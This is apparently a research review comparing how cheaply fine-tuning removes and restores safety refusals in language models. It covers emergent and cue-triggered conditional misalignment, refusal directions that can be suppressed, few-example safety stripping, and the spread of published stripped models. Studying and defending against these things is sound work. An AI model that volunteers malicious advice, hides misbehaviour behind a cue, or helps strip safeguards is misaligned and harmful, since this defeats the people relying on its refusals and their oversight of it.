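A model with emergent misalignment volunteers something harmful when nobody asked, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance and then suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

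*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also found that misalignment was easy to undo. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, because of one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though it was unrelated to the insecure code.

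The published counts of good examples disagree. Wang and colleagues report 120 examples from 35 steps of four examples each, which would be 140. Elsewhere in the paper they give 200 and "a few hundred". OpenAI's article gives 30 steps, which at four examples each does make 120. The true figure is probably between 120 and 200, far below the 6,000 bad examples. But this doesn't show that repair needs 30 to 50 times fewer examples than damage, because 6,000 was the size of the training set, not the smallest number that would have caused the fault.

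The exact count of 120 examples matters less than what they restored, which was good behaviour on innocent questions. The researchers asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. This test is a poor guide to whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse them scored only 7% for misalignment. So a hospital can't tell from this result whether its repaired model will refuse to explain how to poison someone.

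On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of repair. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues claim only that this kind of misalignment is easy to reverse.

OpenAI's researchers also reversed the misalignment without retraining. Inside GPT-4o they found patterns of activity that seem to correspond to kinds of character. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active after the bad training. Suppressing it while the model ran made the model's answers less misaligned, and strengthening it in a healthy model made them more so. According to OpenAI, suppression worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code, but less well on one trained to give bad legal information. GPT-4o is a closed model, but *Data Attribution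 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where adjusting a single pattern of this kind brought the rate of misaligned answers back to nearly normal.

Emergent misalignment may be less common in open-weight models than these experiments suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 of them on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and another three did once. The misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of its new task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Someone who saves copies during training may therefore be able to go back to an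 earlier one instead of repairing the model. The results are a little less reassuring for a hospital, because when the bad training data was medical, stopping early avoided a related fault, a spread of untruthful answers, in only 67% of cases.

### When a repaired model still misbehaves

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training removes emergent misalignment or only hides it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common when the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to put its answer inside Python code, a format that resembled the insecure code it was trained on. They call this conditional misalignment because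 the bad behaviour depends on a cue in the request.

The cue made misaligned answers about ten times as common, but they were still only 0.41% of the total. The researchers asked eight questions 100 times each and ran the whole experiment three times, so roughly ten of 2,400 answers were misaligned with the cue, against about one without it. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Still, the unmodified GPT-4o gave none, and the same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

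The paper's larger figures come from models trained on good and bad examples mixed together from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding cue and less than 0.4% without it. Training on good examples afterwards worked rather well by comparison. The cue can also be a subject instead of a format. In one mixture, a fifth of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

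A more realistic repair left much more misbehaviour in place. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues build on, gave a misaligned model standard safety training on chat-style requests. The model stopped misbehaving in chat tests, so it would look fully repaired to anyone who only chatted with it, but up to 70% of its misbehaviour remained in tests where it carried out tasks on its own.

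The 120 examples in OpenAI's experiment were therefore enough for the model to pass a test made of ordinary questions, but nobody has established how many it would take to remove the conditional fault. The number may depend on the kind of good example used. Dubiński and colleagues used general conversation, and secure code might have worked better against a fault that insecure code had caused.

### What a repairer should test

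A model can fail mainly in the field it was adapted for, so it should be tested on harmful requests from that field as well as general ones. Before Chhabra and colleagues repaired it, the medical version of Llama 2 refused all 100 general harmful requests but answered 28.8% of harmful medical ones. A hospital should put harmful medical requests to the original, damaged and repaired models, and score all three with the same judges. It should also ask harmless questions that sound alarming, such as what dose of a drug is dangerous, since its doctors need the answers.

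The hospital should then repeat the tests in the format of its own training data. If it trained the model on discharge letters, it should write some of the harmful requests and some of the innocent questions as discharge letters. If the model will look up records or send messages by itself, the tests should include those tasks.

Rare faults take many attempts to find. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, and each answer is independent, 100 answers give a tester about a one in three chance of seeing a bad one. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 730 answers, all to prompts that contain the right cue.

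Someone who downloads a model that a stranger fine-tuned may not know what the cue is. They can vary the subject, format and task of their tests as widely as possible, but clean results can't rule out a cue they haven't tried. If they have the original model and good data of their own, it may be safer to discard the damaged copy and fine-tune the original again.

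## Why small changes work in both directions

Ten training examples can remove refusals from a model with billions of weights, and one example can restore them. This is partly because refusal depends on a small part of what happens inside a model, so a small change can turn it off or on. That suggests removal and repair should take about the same effort, but there is also evidence that trained models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour, which would make removal easier. Repair may also be easy for reasons unrelated to how easy removal is.

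### A few directions control refusal

Some repairs strengthen the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether this direction controls refusal or only accompanies it. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing activity along the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding to it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous.

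Later researchers found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crime, declining a request that lacks necessary details, and refusing something harmless by mistake. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Typical cosines between the refusal directions were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

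Even so, strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Suppressing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly ended safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

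The number of directions involved in refusal also seems to vary between models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), suppressing one direction was enough to stop most refusals in the smaller Qwen3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. It is therefore safer to say that refusal depends on a few directions than on just one.

If refusals on different subjects share a control, damaging them in one subject should weaken them in others. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on 300 harmful examples from general subjects, then asked it for malicious code. It complied with 92% to 98% of requests on three tests. Two training sets of the same size specifically about cyberattacks did less damage.

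### Safety training mostly changes the first words

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models with the base models they were built from. They gave each pair the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

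The chat models also opened their refusals in very few ways. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tried starting the base models' responses with the opening of a refusal, though these models had received no safety training. The most effective opening cut harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models can evidently already continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve a lot just by getting the model to start one.

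This helps explain why so little training can remove a safeguard. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Repair would take similarly little training if restoring the opening words of a refusal also restored the rest.

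A model that begins to refuse doesn't always follow through. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned their coding model on cyberattack data, it still gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 90% on 32 harmful requests. On 22 of those, it began to refuse and then supplied harmful content anyway. The damage extended beyond the opening words, and a test that only searched for refusal phrases would have missed it.

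Shallow safety training may result from how developers train models. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write training examples have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it, so a model rarely sees how to recover from a bad start. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training signal also weakens for later tokens. But safety training doesn't have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as the standard method, and the effect lasted well past the opening. The effort needed to remove or restore safeguards could be quite different for a model trained this way.

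### One refusal pushes the weights much as hundreds do

Training changes a model's weights using a gradient, a list of how fast the model's error would rise if each weight increased. A toy model might have only two weights, set at 3 and 2, and be trained on an example that teaches it to refuse. If the error rises by 4 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second, the gradient is (4, 1). Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error, so a step of one-tenth of the gradient takes them to 2.6 and 1.9.

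Suppose an example of a harmful answer has the gradient (−4, −1). A step of the same size takes the weights back to 3 and 2. The two examples have opposite gradients, so one step on either example undoes one step on the other.

Rank is the number of independent patterns in a table of numbers. A layer's weights form a table, and so does their gradient. If a small gradient has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), the second row is half the first, so one pattern describes the whole table and its rank is one. If the rows are (4, 2) and (1, 3), neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two.

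Real gradients rarely line up exactly, so researchers measure how much of the table its strongest patterns account for. Each pattern's share is the square of its strength divided by the sum of the squares for all the patterns. If a table has two patterns with strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

Zhang and colleagues, who repaired models with one refusal, measured this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Out of thousands of possible patterns, the 20 strongest accounted for between 86% and 95% of the safety gradient. The gradient from a single broadly worded refusal also overlapped with the average from their whole set of refusals, by between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. One refusal pushes the weights in much the same directions as hundreds do, which plausibly explains why one is enough for a repair. Moving the weights along only 20 to 50 of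 these patterns also restored refusals, though too large a move made the model refuse harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the error, the number of training steps is at most proportional to

rank × (steepest curvature / a measure of how strongly the error slopes towards its minimum) × log(starting error / target error)

This formula does not include the number of weights, so a larger model need not take more steps to repair. It also contains nothing specific to safety, so the same result applies to removing safeguards if training on harmful examples meets the same assumptions.

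The paper also states that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful ones, as in the two-weight example. This would strongly support equal costs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the angle between the directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this claim. They trained five small Llama and Qwen models on safe answers, harmful answers and maths problems, and measured the overlap between the resulting weight changes. Their measure ignores whether a change goes forwards or backwards along a line, so exact opposites would get the highest possible score. But the safe and harmful changes were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar.

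These results can both be right, because Zhang and colleagues looked at the gradient from a single step, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the total change after training on thousands of examples. Two training runs can start by changing the weights in opposite directions but not stay opposite over many steps. For now, the evidence that safety gradients are low-rank is much better than the evidence that they are the reverse of harmful ones.

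### The pull of pretraining

In the two-weight example, both directions are equally hard. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that real models return to their pretraining behaviour more easily than they move away from it. The paper calls this tendency to return "elasticity" and derives it from the link between prediction and data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict better therefore trains it to store its data in fewer bits. Because its capacity is limited, a model saves the most bits overall by fitting the largest dataset best, and the pretraining text is far larger than the set of safety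 examples.

Ji and colleagues then add a third dataset, much smaller than either, to represent later fine-tuning. They prove that as this dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two at rates that depend on their sizes:

rate for the safety data ≈ k × rate for the pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the model loses its fit to the safety data 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, give or take a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. The theory predicts that removing safeguards takes much less data than adding them.

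However, the proof assumes the model was trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new one. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

To test the prediction, the researchers saved three copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Across three Llama models and three datasets, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The table shows the results on safety data for the first and third copies.

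| Model | Error going back | Error going forward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 | 16% |

The differences all point the same way, but they are small compared with the gap of several orders of magnitude that the theory allows. They are also differences in error, which do not convert directly into numbers of examples. And because the training data contained different answers in each direction, the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

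In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters tested, and in models with more pretraining. If this holds more widely, a developer can't make refusals last just by adding more safety training of the same kind.

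The one-example repair is hard to reconcile with elasticity. If fine-tuning on harmful examples returned a model to its pretraining state, restoring its refusals should take about as much work as the original safety training. Either the damaged model has kept something from that training, or basic refusals take very few examples to teach from scratch.

### Broad misbehaviour is easier to learn

Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples often learn to misbehave in general, not only on that subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, ICLR 2026) investigates why. It found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if its training includes a penalty for changing in other ways. But the general behaviour gave a lower training error than the narrow behaviour, survived disturbances to the model better, and had more influence on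 the model's predictions of pretraining text.

Models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with the same internal direction for general misalignment. This could explain why correct health advice repaired a model that insecure code had damaged, since both datasets would affect the same direction. It also fits the idea that training can damage or repair a model with a small change. But Soligo and colleagues compared broad misalignment with narrow misalignment, not with good behaviour, so their result doesn't predict whether damage or repair should take more examples.

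Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, compared damage and repair more directly by training one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. With this data, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky training. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed of the repair disappeared, and the second round of risky training worked.

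Their test used eight harmless questions, and the misalignment barely showed up in StrongREJECT scores, so the result is about general misbehaviour, not refusals. It is still a reason to be cautious about any count of repair examples, because part of the effect may come from the style of the new answers.

### Testing the inference from cheap repair to cheap removal

Someone who restores a model's refusals with one training example might conclude that removing them also took little training. In the two-weight example, this is correct, because the safe and unsafe models are two points on a line and the distance between them is the same in both directions. Shared refusal directions, shallow safety training and low-rank gradients all suggest that ordinary chat models are somewhat similar. Elasticity would further strengthen the inference. If restoring refusals takes little training even when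 it works against the model's tendencies, removing them should take even less.

But repair may take little training only because the original safety training survives the removal. The training needed for repair would then depend on what the removal left intact, not on how much training the removal took. For example, a hardened model might take 10,000 harmful examples to break, but if most of what produced its refusals is still there, one example might bring them back. If a developer filtered a model's pretraining data, the ease of restoring its refusals also doesn't show how much training it would take to teach the model the missing knowledge.

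One sign that a safety mechanism has survived would be that the damaged model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal activity of three models that complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests. In the models' later layers, the detectors had an AUC above 0.97. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But Tian and colleagues trained a new detector for each damaged model, so the original safety mechanism could have changed a good deal without their noticing.

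In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They trained harm detectors on six original models and used them unchanged on copies that had each been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The scores ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But scores for three base models that had never had safety training were between 0.907 and 0.944, almost as high as for the chat versions. Models seem to learn to recognise harm mostly in pretraining, so the survival of this ability is poor evidence that the safety training survived.

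The more important question is whether a damaged model can still turn its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Lee and colleagues ran a damaged model and replaced the activity in one layer with the original model's activity. When they did this at or beyond a certain depth, refusals returned, even though the later layers were still damaged. Those layers could evidently still produce a refusal given the right input.

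Other evidence suggests that the refusal mechanism does not survive intact. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked the refusal directions of a Llama model during fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the original directions less and less, and the directions themselves moved. This fits Chhabra and colleagues' finding that repair worked much better with the original model's refusal direction than with the damaged model's. The effect also depends on the type of attack. According to *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), training on openly harmful examples weakened the signal of harm in a model's later layers, while another attack shifted the model's activity in a direction unrelated to harm.

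Lee and colleagues found that safeguards can be removed in more than one way. They kept fine-tuning from changing the first 18 of a Llama model's 32 layers, where the original model's activity had restored refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, down from over 90%, and the damage was now in the later layers. A repair that undid the largest parts of the change to the weights restored refusals in four models after short fine-tuning. On the Llama model, though, ordinary differences in training weakened the repair, and an attacker who planned for it defeated it. Two removals can therefore have the same effect on refusals but differ in how easily a given repair reverses them, which does not fit easily with the picture of a single line.

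To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could count how many examples it takes to teach a base model to refuse, and how many it takes to restore the same level of refusal in a damaged chat model from the same family. If repair takes far fewer, something from the original safety training has survived. If the numbers are similar, survival isn't needed to explain why repair takes so few examples, and refusal is probably a small change from either starting point. This second result is quite plausible, because the base models gave safe answers once they had the opening of a refusal.

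Even that result would apply only to models with ordinary safety training. The inference holds for hardened models only if repairing them also takes more resources.

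## The two costs side by side, and who acts last

Most published cost figures come from researchers who measured either removal or repair, each using their own models and tests. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both with the same training methods and the same test. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who repaired models with one example.) Its results are the most direct evidence so far on whether removal and repair cost about the same.

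### Removal and repair on the same models

The team tried six training methods for removing the safeguards from each of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the methods, including LoRA, teach a model to imitate example answers. The other two are preference methods, which train a model to favour one of two answers to the same question. The dataset used to remove the safeguards had 390 harmful questions, 30 in each of 13 categories.

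To measure the damage, the researchers asked each model 1,900 other harmful questions and had three AI classifiers vote on whether each response was unsafe. On 200 responses that people also labelled, the vote matched the human label 84% of the time. The table shows the share of unsafe responses.

| Model | Original | After the least effective removal | After the most effective removal |
|---|---|---|---|
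| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 41.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.1% | 56.0% | 78.1% |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.8% | 33.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 2.1% | 79.6% |

Gemma 2 went from the safest model to the least safe. Five of the six methods left it at 22.6% or lower, and even retraining all of its weights, instead of a small add-on, reached only 51.3%. But an attacker needs just one method that works, so Gemma 2's resistance does little more than cause some failed attempts first.

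Removing the safeguards from the other three models took very few examples. With one of the methods, 13 examples (one from each category) made the models much less safe, and the damage levelled off at 65 examples. Removal also did little harm to the models' ordinary abilities. Their average score on four benchmarks was 74.7 before removal and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method. Part of the largest drop came from answers that counted as errors because they were in the wrong format.

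Zhang and colleagues tried to repair Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with either 500 examples from HH-RLHF or 950 from Safe-RLHF. Both are public collections of paired answers in which one answer is safer than the other, and Safe-RLHF covers more kinds of harm. The 950 examples worked better, but most of the repairs were partial. In one case, the 500 examples cut Llama 3.1's unsafe responses from 74% to 63%, still far above the original 35%.

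DPO, a preference method, worked best for repair, though it had been one of the weakest at removal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two jobs use different data. Removal training has to break a fixed pattern, since a model's refusals are much alike. Safe answers vary widely, and a model that copies their wording may not learn what makes them safe. But DPO was also the slowest method and generally did the most harm to Llama 3.1's ordinary abilities. The largest recorded loss, though, came from a LoRA repair, which cut one Llama model's average benchmark score from 77.5 to 55.8.

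Repair sometimes made a model less safe. This happened with three of the six methods on copies of Gemma 2 that had resisted removal, and occasionally on copies of Llama 3.1 that removal had barely damaged. A plausible reason is that the safer answer in each pair only has to be safer than the other one, so it is not always a refusal. A model that already refused nearly every harmful request could learn from such answers to refuse less. A repairer should therefore test a model first and leave it alone if its safeguards still work.

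The number of examples needed for repair seems to depend heavily on how well the repairer chooses them. In these results, 13 examples did serious damage and 950 only partly undid it, but the comparison is uneven because the team looked for the smallest number that would cause damage and did not do the same for repair. They also repaired the model with general-purpose safety data, whereas the one-example repair used a refusal that researchers had searched for.

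It also depends on what the repairer knows about the damage. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which is fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) damaged three models using one template, then repaired them using either the same template or a different one. RESTA, the repair that adds a "safety vector" to the weights, left Llama 2 answering from 2.3% to 66.9% of harmful requests, depending on the templates. Some repairs also erased the skill that the fine-tuning had taught.

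Guo and colleagues timed five repair methods on a Gemma 2 model. The repairs took between 4.5 and 118 minutes, which costs between 15 cents and $3.93 on one chip at $2 per GPU-hour. Their own method took 16 minutes. On Llama 2, it cut the attack success rate from 62.1% to 2.4% and preserved the new skill, but the rate rose to 19.7% when they switched the repaired model to a bare template. They conclude that all such repairs depend on the prompt. This conclusion is a little harsh on their own method, because the original, undamaged Llama 2 answered 18.6% of harmful requests in the bare template. The other four methods did worse, with rates between 22.3% and 42.3%.

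### Five rounds of removal and repair

Zhang and colleagues also alternately removed and repaired the safeguards on one Llama 3.1 model for five rounds. They ran the experiment three times, changing only the repair data.

Repair with the 950 Safe-RLHF examples worked well, but each repair left the model a little less safe than the previous one had. Each removal also tended to leave it a little less unsafe than the previous removal had. With the 500 HH-RLHF examples, only the first repair made a clear difference, and the model then stayed at around 77% through later removals and repairs.

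In the third version, the team repaired the model with the same 390 questions they had used to damage it, this time favouring the refusals. This repair data was the most effective of the three, but the scores after removal and after repair still drifted towards each other. Reversing the data should have reversed the damage if removal and repair were opposite steps along one line, as in the two-weight example. One reason it didn't may be that each round trains a new add-on and merges it into the weights, leaving traces of all the earlier rounds. Ordinary abilities declined modestly over the five rounds in every version.

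The HH-RLHF result also shows that acting last is not enough for a defender. The defender acted last in every round, but the final model still gave unsafe responses to about three-quarters of the questions.

Long exchanges like this are probably rare, because an attacker who has stripped a model can keep that copy, and a host that receives a damaged one can often go back to the original. A more common problem is that the holder of a repaired model keeps training it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took four models that had received extra safety training and fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. All four lost their safety, and one went from 0.09 to 0.83 on the StrongREJECT scale, where higher scores are less safe. Llama 3 8B, with its developer's own safeguards, scored only 0.12 after the same treatment. When at least a fifth of the conversations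 were harmful, Llama lost this advantage, and one of the four models scored up to 0.20 lower than Llama. None of these was a repaired model, but the result suggests that safeguards added late can be fragile. A hospital should repair its model after the last round of training, and test it again after any further change.

### A ledger

Let *a* be the cost of removing a model's safeguards and *r* the cost of restoring them. Suppose that for a hypothetical model, *a* is $200, *r* is $0.50, and downloading a copy costs $1 in time and bandwidth. Suppose also that removal and restoration always work.

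When the attacker acts last, the only cost that matters is *a*. Suppose that a fraudster downloads the model, strips its safeguards and runs it at home, at a cost of $201. A new method that cuts *r* to 5 cents, or to nothing, would not change that cost, because no one else can change the weights on the fraudster's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that developers cannot guarantee that other users will adopt a fix.

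The value of *r* matters a great deal when the host acts last. Suppose that the fraudster uploads harmful examples to a fine-tuning service, which trains the model, repairs it and runs it on its own servers. The fraudster has wasted $200. If the service has 10,000 customers' models to repair, it pays $5,000. If *r* were $50, it would pay $500,000, and might well repair only the models that failed a test, or none.

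Real hosts may not have such a favourable ratio. One early removal of safeguards through a fine-tuning service cost less than 20 cents, less than most of the repairs that Guo and colleagues timed. A host can still afford to spend more per model than the attacker, since it can add a dollar or two to the price of each job, but spending more won't fix a repair method that only partly works.

Finally, suppose that someone pays $200 to strip the model and publishes the result, and 10,000 people download it. Removal has cost 2 cents per user, and the publisher has already paid it. Each user pays $1. In general, a user pays whichever is lower:

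removal cost *a*, plus a download of the original, or a download of a stripped copy

Once a stripped copy is public, the second option nearly always costs less. If the developer had made the model a hundred times more expensive to strip, *a* would be $20,000, but users would still pay $1 as long as one person was willing to spend that much and share the result.

Cheap repair couldn't make up for this even if defenders could reach all 10,000 copies. Repairing them all would cost $5,000, or 25 times what the publisher spent, and defenders would have spent more than the publisher from the 401st copy onwards.

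| Who changes the weights last | Cost to someone who wants a stripped model | Effect of cutting *r* from 50 cents to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | $201 | None |
| A host with 10,000 customers' models | $200, wasted | The host saves $5,000 |
| The publisher of a stripped copy | $1 | None |

Published copies also multiply without further work by their maker. In the 10a Labs survey, other people made about 1,800 repackaged copies of one producer's 192 stripped models. The company mentioned earlier that sells access to a stripped model charges $0.20 per million input tokens.

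The difference between $201 and $1 matters most for people with little skill or patience, since a professional team could easily pay either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for release decisions, measuring how long withholding a model delays each kind of actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open-weight models favour attackers. The cost comparison supports this for copies that attackers hold or publish, but not for copies on the servers of a host that wants them safe.

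### Where cheap repair has value

Cheap repair is useful wherever the person who holds the weights wants the safeguards back.

Hosts benefit the most, because they also control how requests reach the model. A host can ensure that a repaired model runs only with the template used in the repair, which avoids much of the weakness that Guo and colleagues found. Someone who repairs a model and then passes on the weights can't prevent the next user from changing the template.

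Model hubs such as Hugging Face could offer repairs to people who download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that about a fifth of downloads on Hugging Face went to models adapted by supervised fine-tuning, so many users rely on a stranger's training. Han and Takahashi designed their adapter for companies that download such models and must decide whether to use, repair or block them.

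But a hub can't easily tell which models need the adapter. Han and Takahashi compared each fine-tuned model's refusal direction with the original's and found cosines from 0.18 to 1.00 among the small Llama models alone. The cosine predicted neither how much worse a model had become nor how much the adapter would help. So someone has to test each model's behaviour, which takes longer than attaching the adapter. And a hub can only offer a repaired version, since anyone who wants the stripped one can still choose it.

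Companies that fine-tune models for their own use are well placed to restore safeguards, because they have the original model, the training data and a reason to fix the damage. They still have good grounds to be wary of published success rates. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a repair that returned the rate of harmful answers to about its original level, though less completely for two Llama 2 models that had originally given none. When Guo and colleagues tested the same method on Llama 2, the model still answered between 8% and 87% of harmful requests, depending on the templates. The method also took almost two hours.

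*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found accidental damage after fine-tuning on sentiment classification and code. Accidental damage is the best case for repair because nobody wants it, so nobody will try to undo the repair. For a hospital in this position, the computing needed for repair now costs so little that testing the model properly will probably cost more.

### Do most users rely on hosts?

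A defender of open weights could reply that attackers with private copies are rare. If most people use open-weight models through hosting companies that test and repair them, cheap repair protects most users.

There is some evidence that hosted use is substantial. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that production users often reach open-weight models through hosted services. On one such platform in late 2025, five model families accounted for 87% of the demand the paper displays, so one repair for each family could cover a lot of use. *State of AI* (2026) also found substantial use of open-weight models in over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on another platform, OpenRouter. But neither dataset includes people who run models on their own machines, so neither shows what share of use is hosted. Much of the hosted demand in Li and colleagues'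 data is also for models as their developers released them, which need no repair.

Local use is harder to count. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports an internet search that found about 175,000 machines running open-weight models over 293 days, outside the controls that hosting companies apply. At least 201 of them used standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. Both numbers are minimums, because the search could only find machines exposed to the internet and read instructions that those machines disclosed.

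People also have ordinary reasons to run models themselves. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for enthusiasts, found that members valued privacy and low running costs. One member calculated that a job costing $400 through the cheapest hosted service took $20 of electricity at home. Some wanted to set their own safety standards and complained that commercial filters were "paternalistic". For heavy workloads, though, central computing was often more efficient, which supports the reply for large models.

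The reply's main weakness is that it concerns the average user. Suppose that a million people use a model, 99% of them through hosts that repair it, and that 100 of the million want help with serious harm. Repair affects 99 of those 100 if they use hosts at the same rate as everyone else, but none if they all run their own copies. The second case seems closer to the truth for people who seek out stripped models. 10a Labs found applications built on such models, and the documentation for 43% of them mentions a popular program for running models locally. A host may also be selling the stripped model, and would then not want to repair it.

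To support the reply, researchers would need to know what share of harmful use goes through hosts, how many hosts test and repair the models they run, and how many people move to a private copy when a host refuses to help them. Hosts could provide part of this by recording how many customers leave after a repair.

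## Defences that try to make refusal last

A developer can make a model's safeguards harder to remove only before release, by hardening the model. Hardened models are also the best test of whether safeguards that are easy to restore are also easy to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of hardening methods. One of them, TAR, is meant to help a model keep its safeguards through an attack. Another, SEAM, is meant to make a successful attack ruin the model.

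### TAR: rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard and attacks a copy of it with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The developer then measures how unsafe the copy is and adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would do less damage, discards the copy, and repeats the process with a new copy of the adjusted model.

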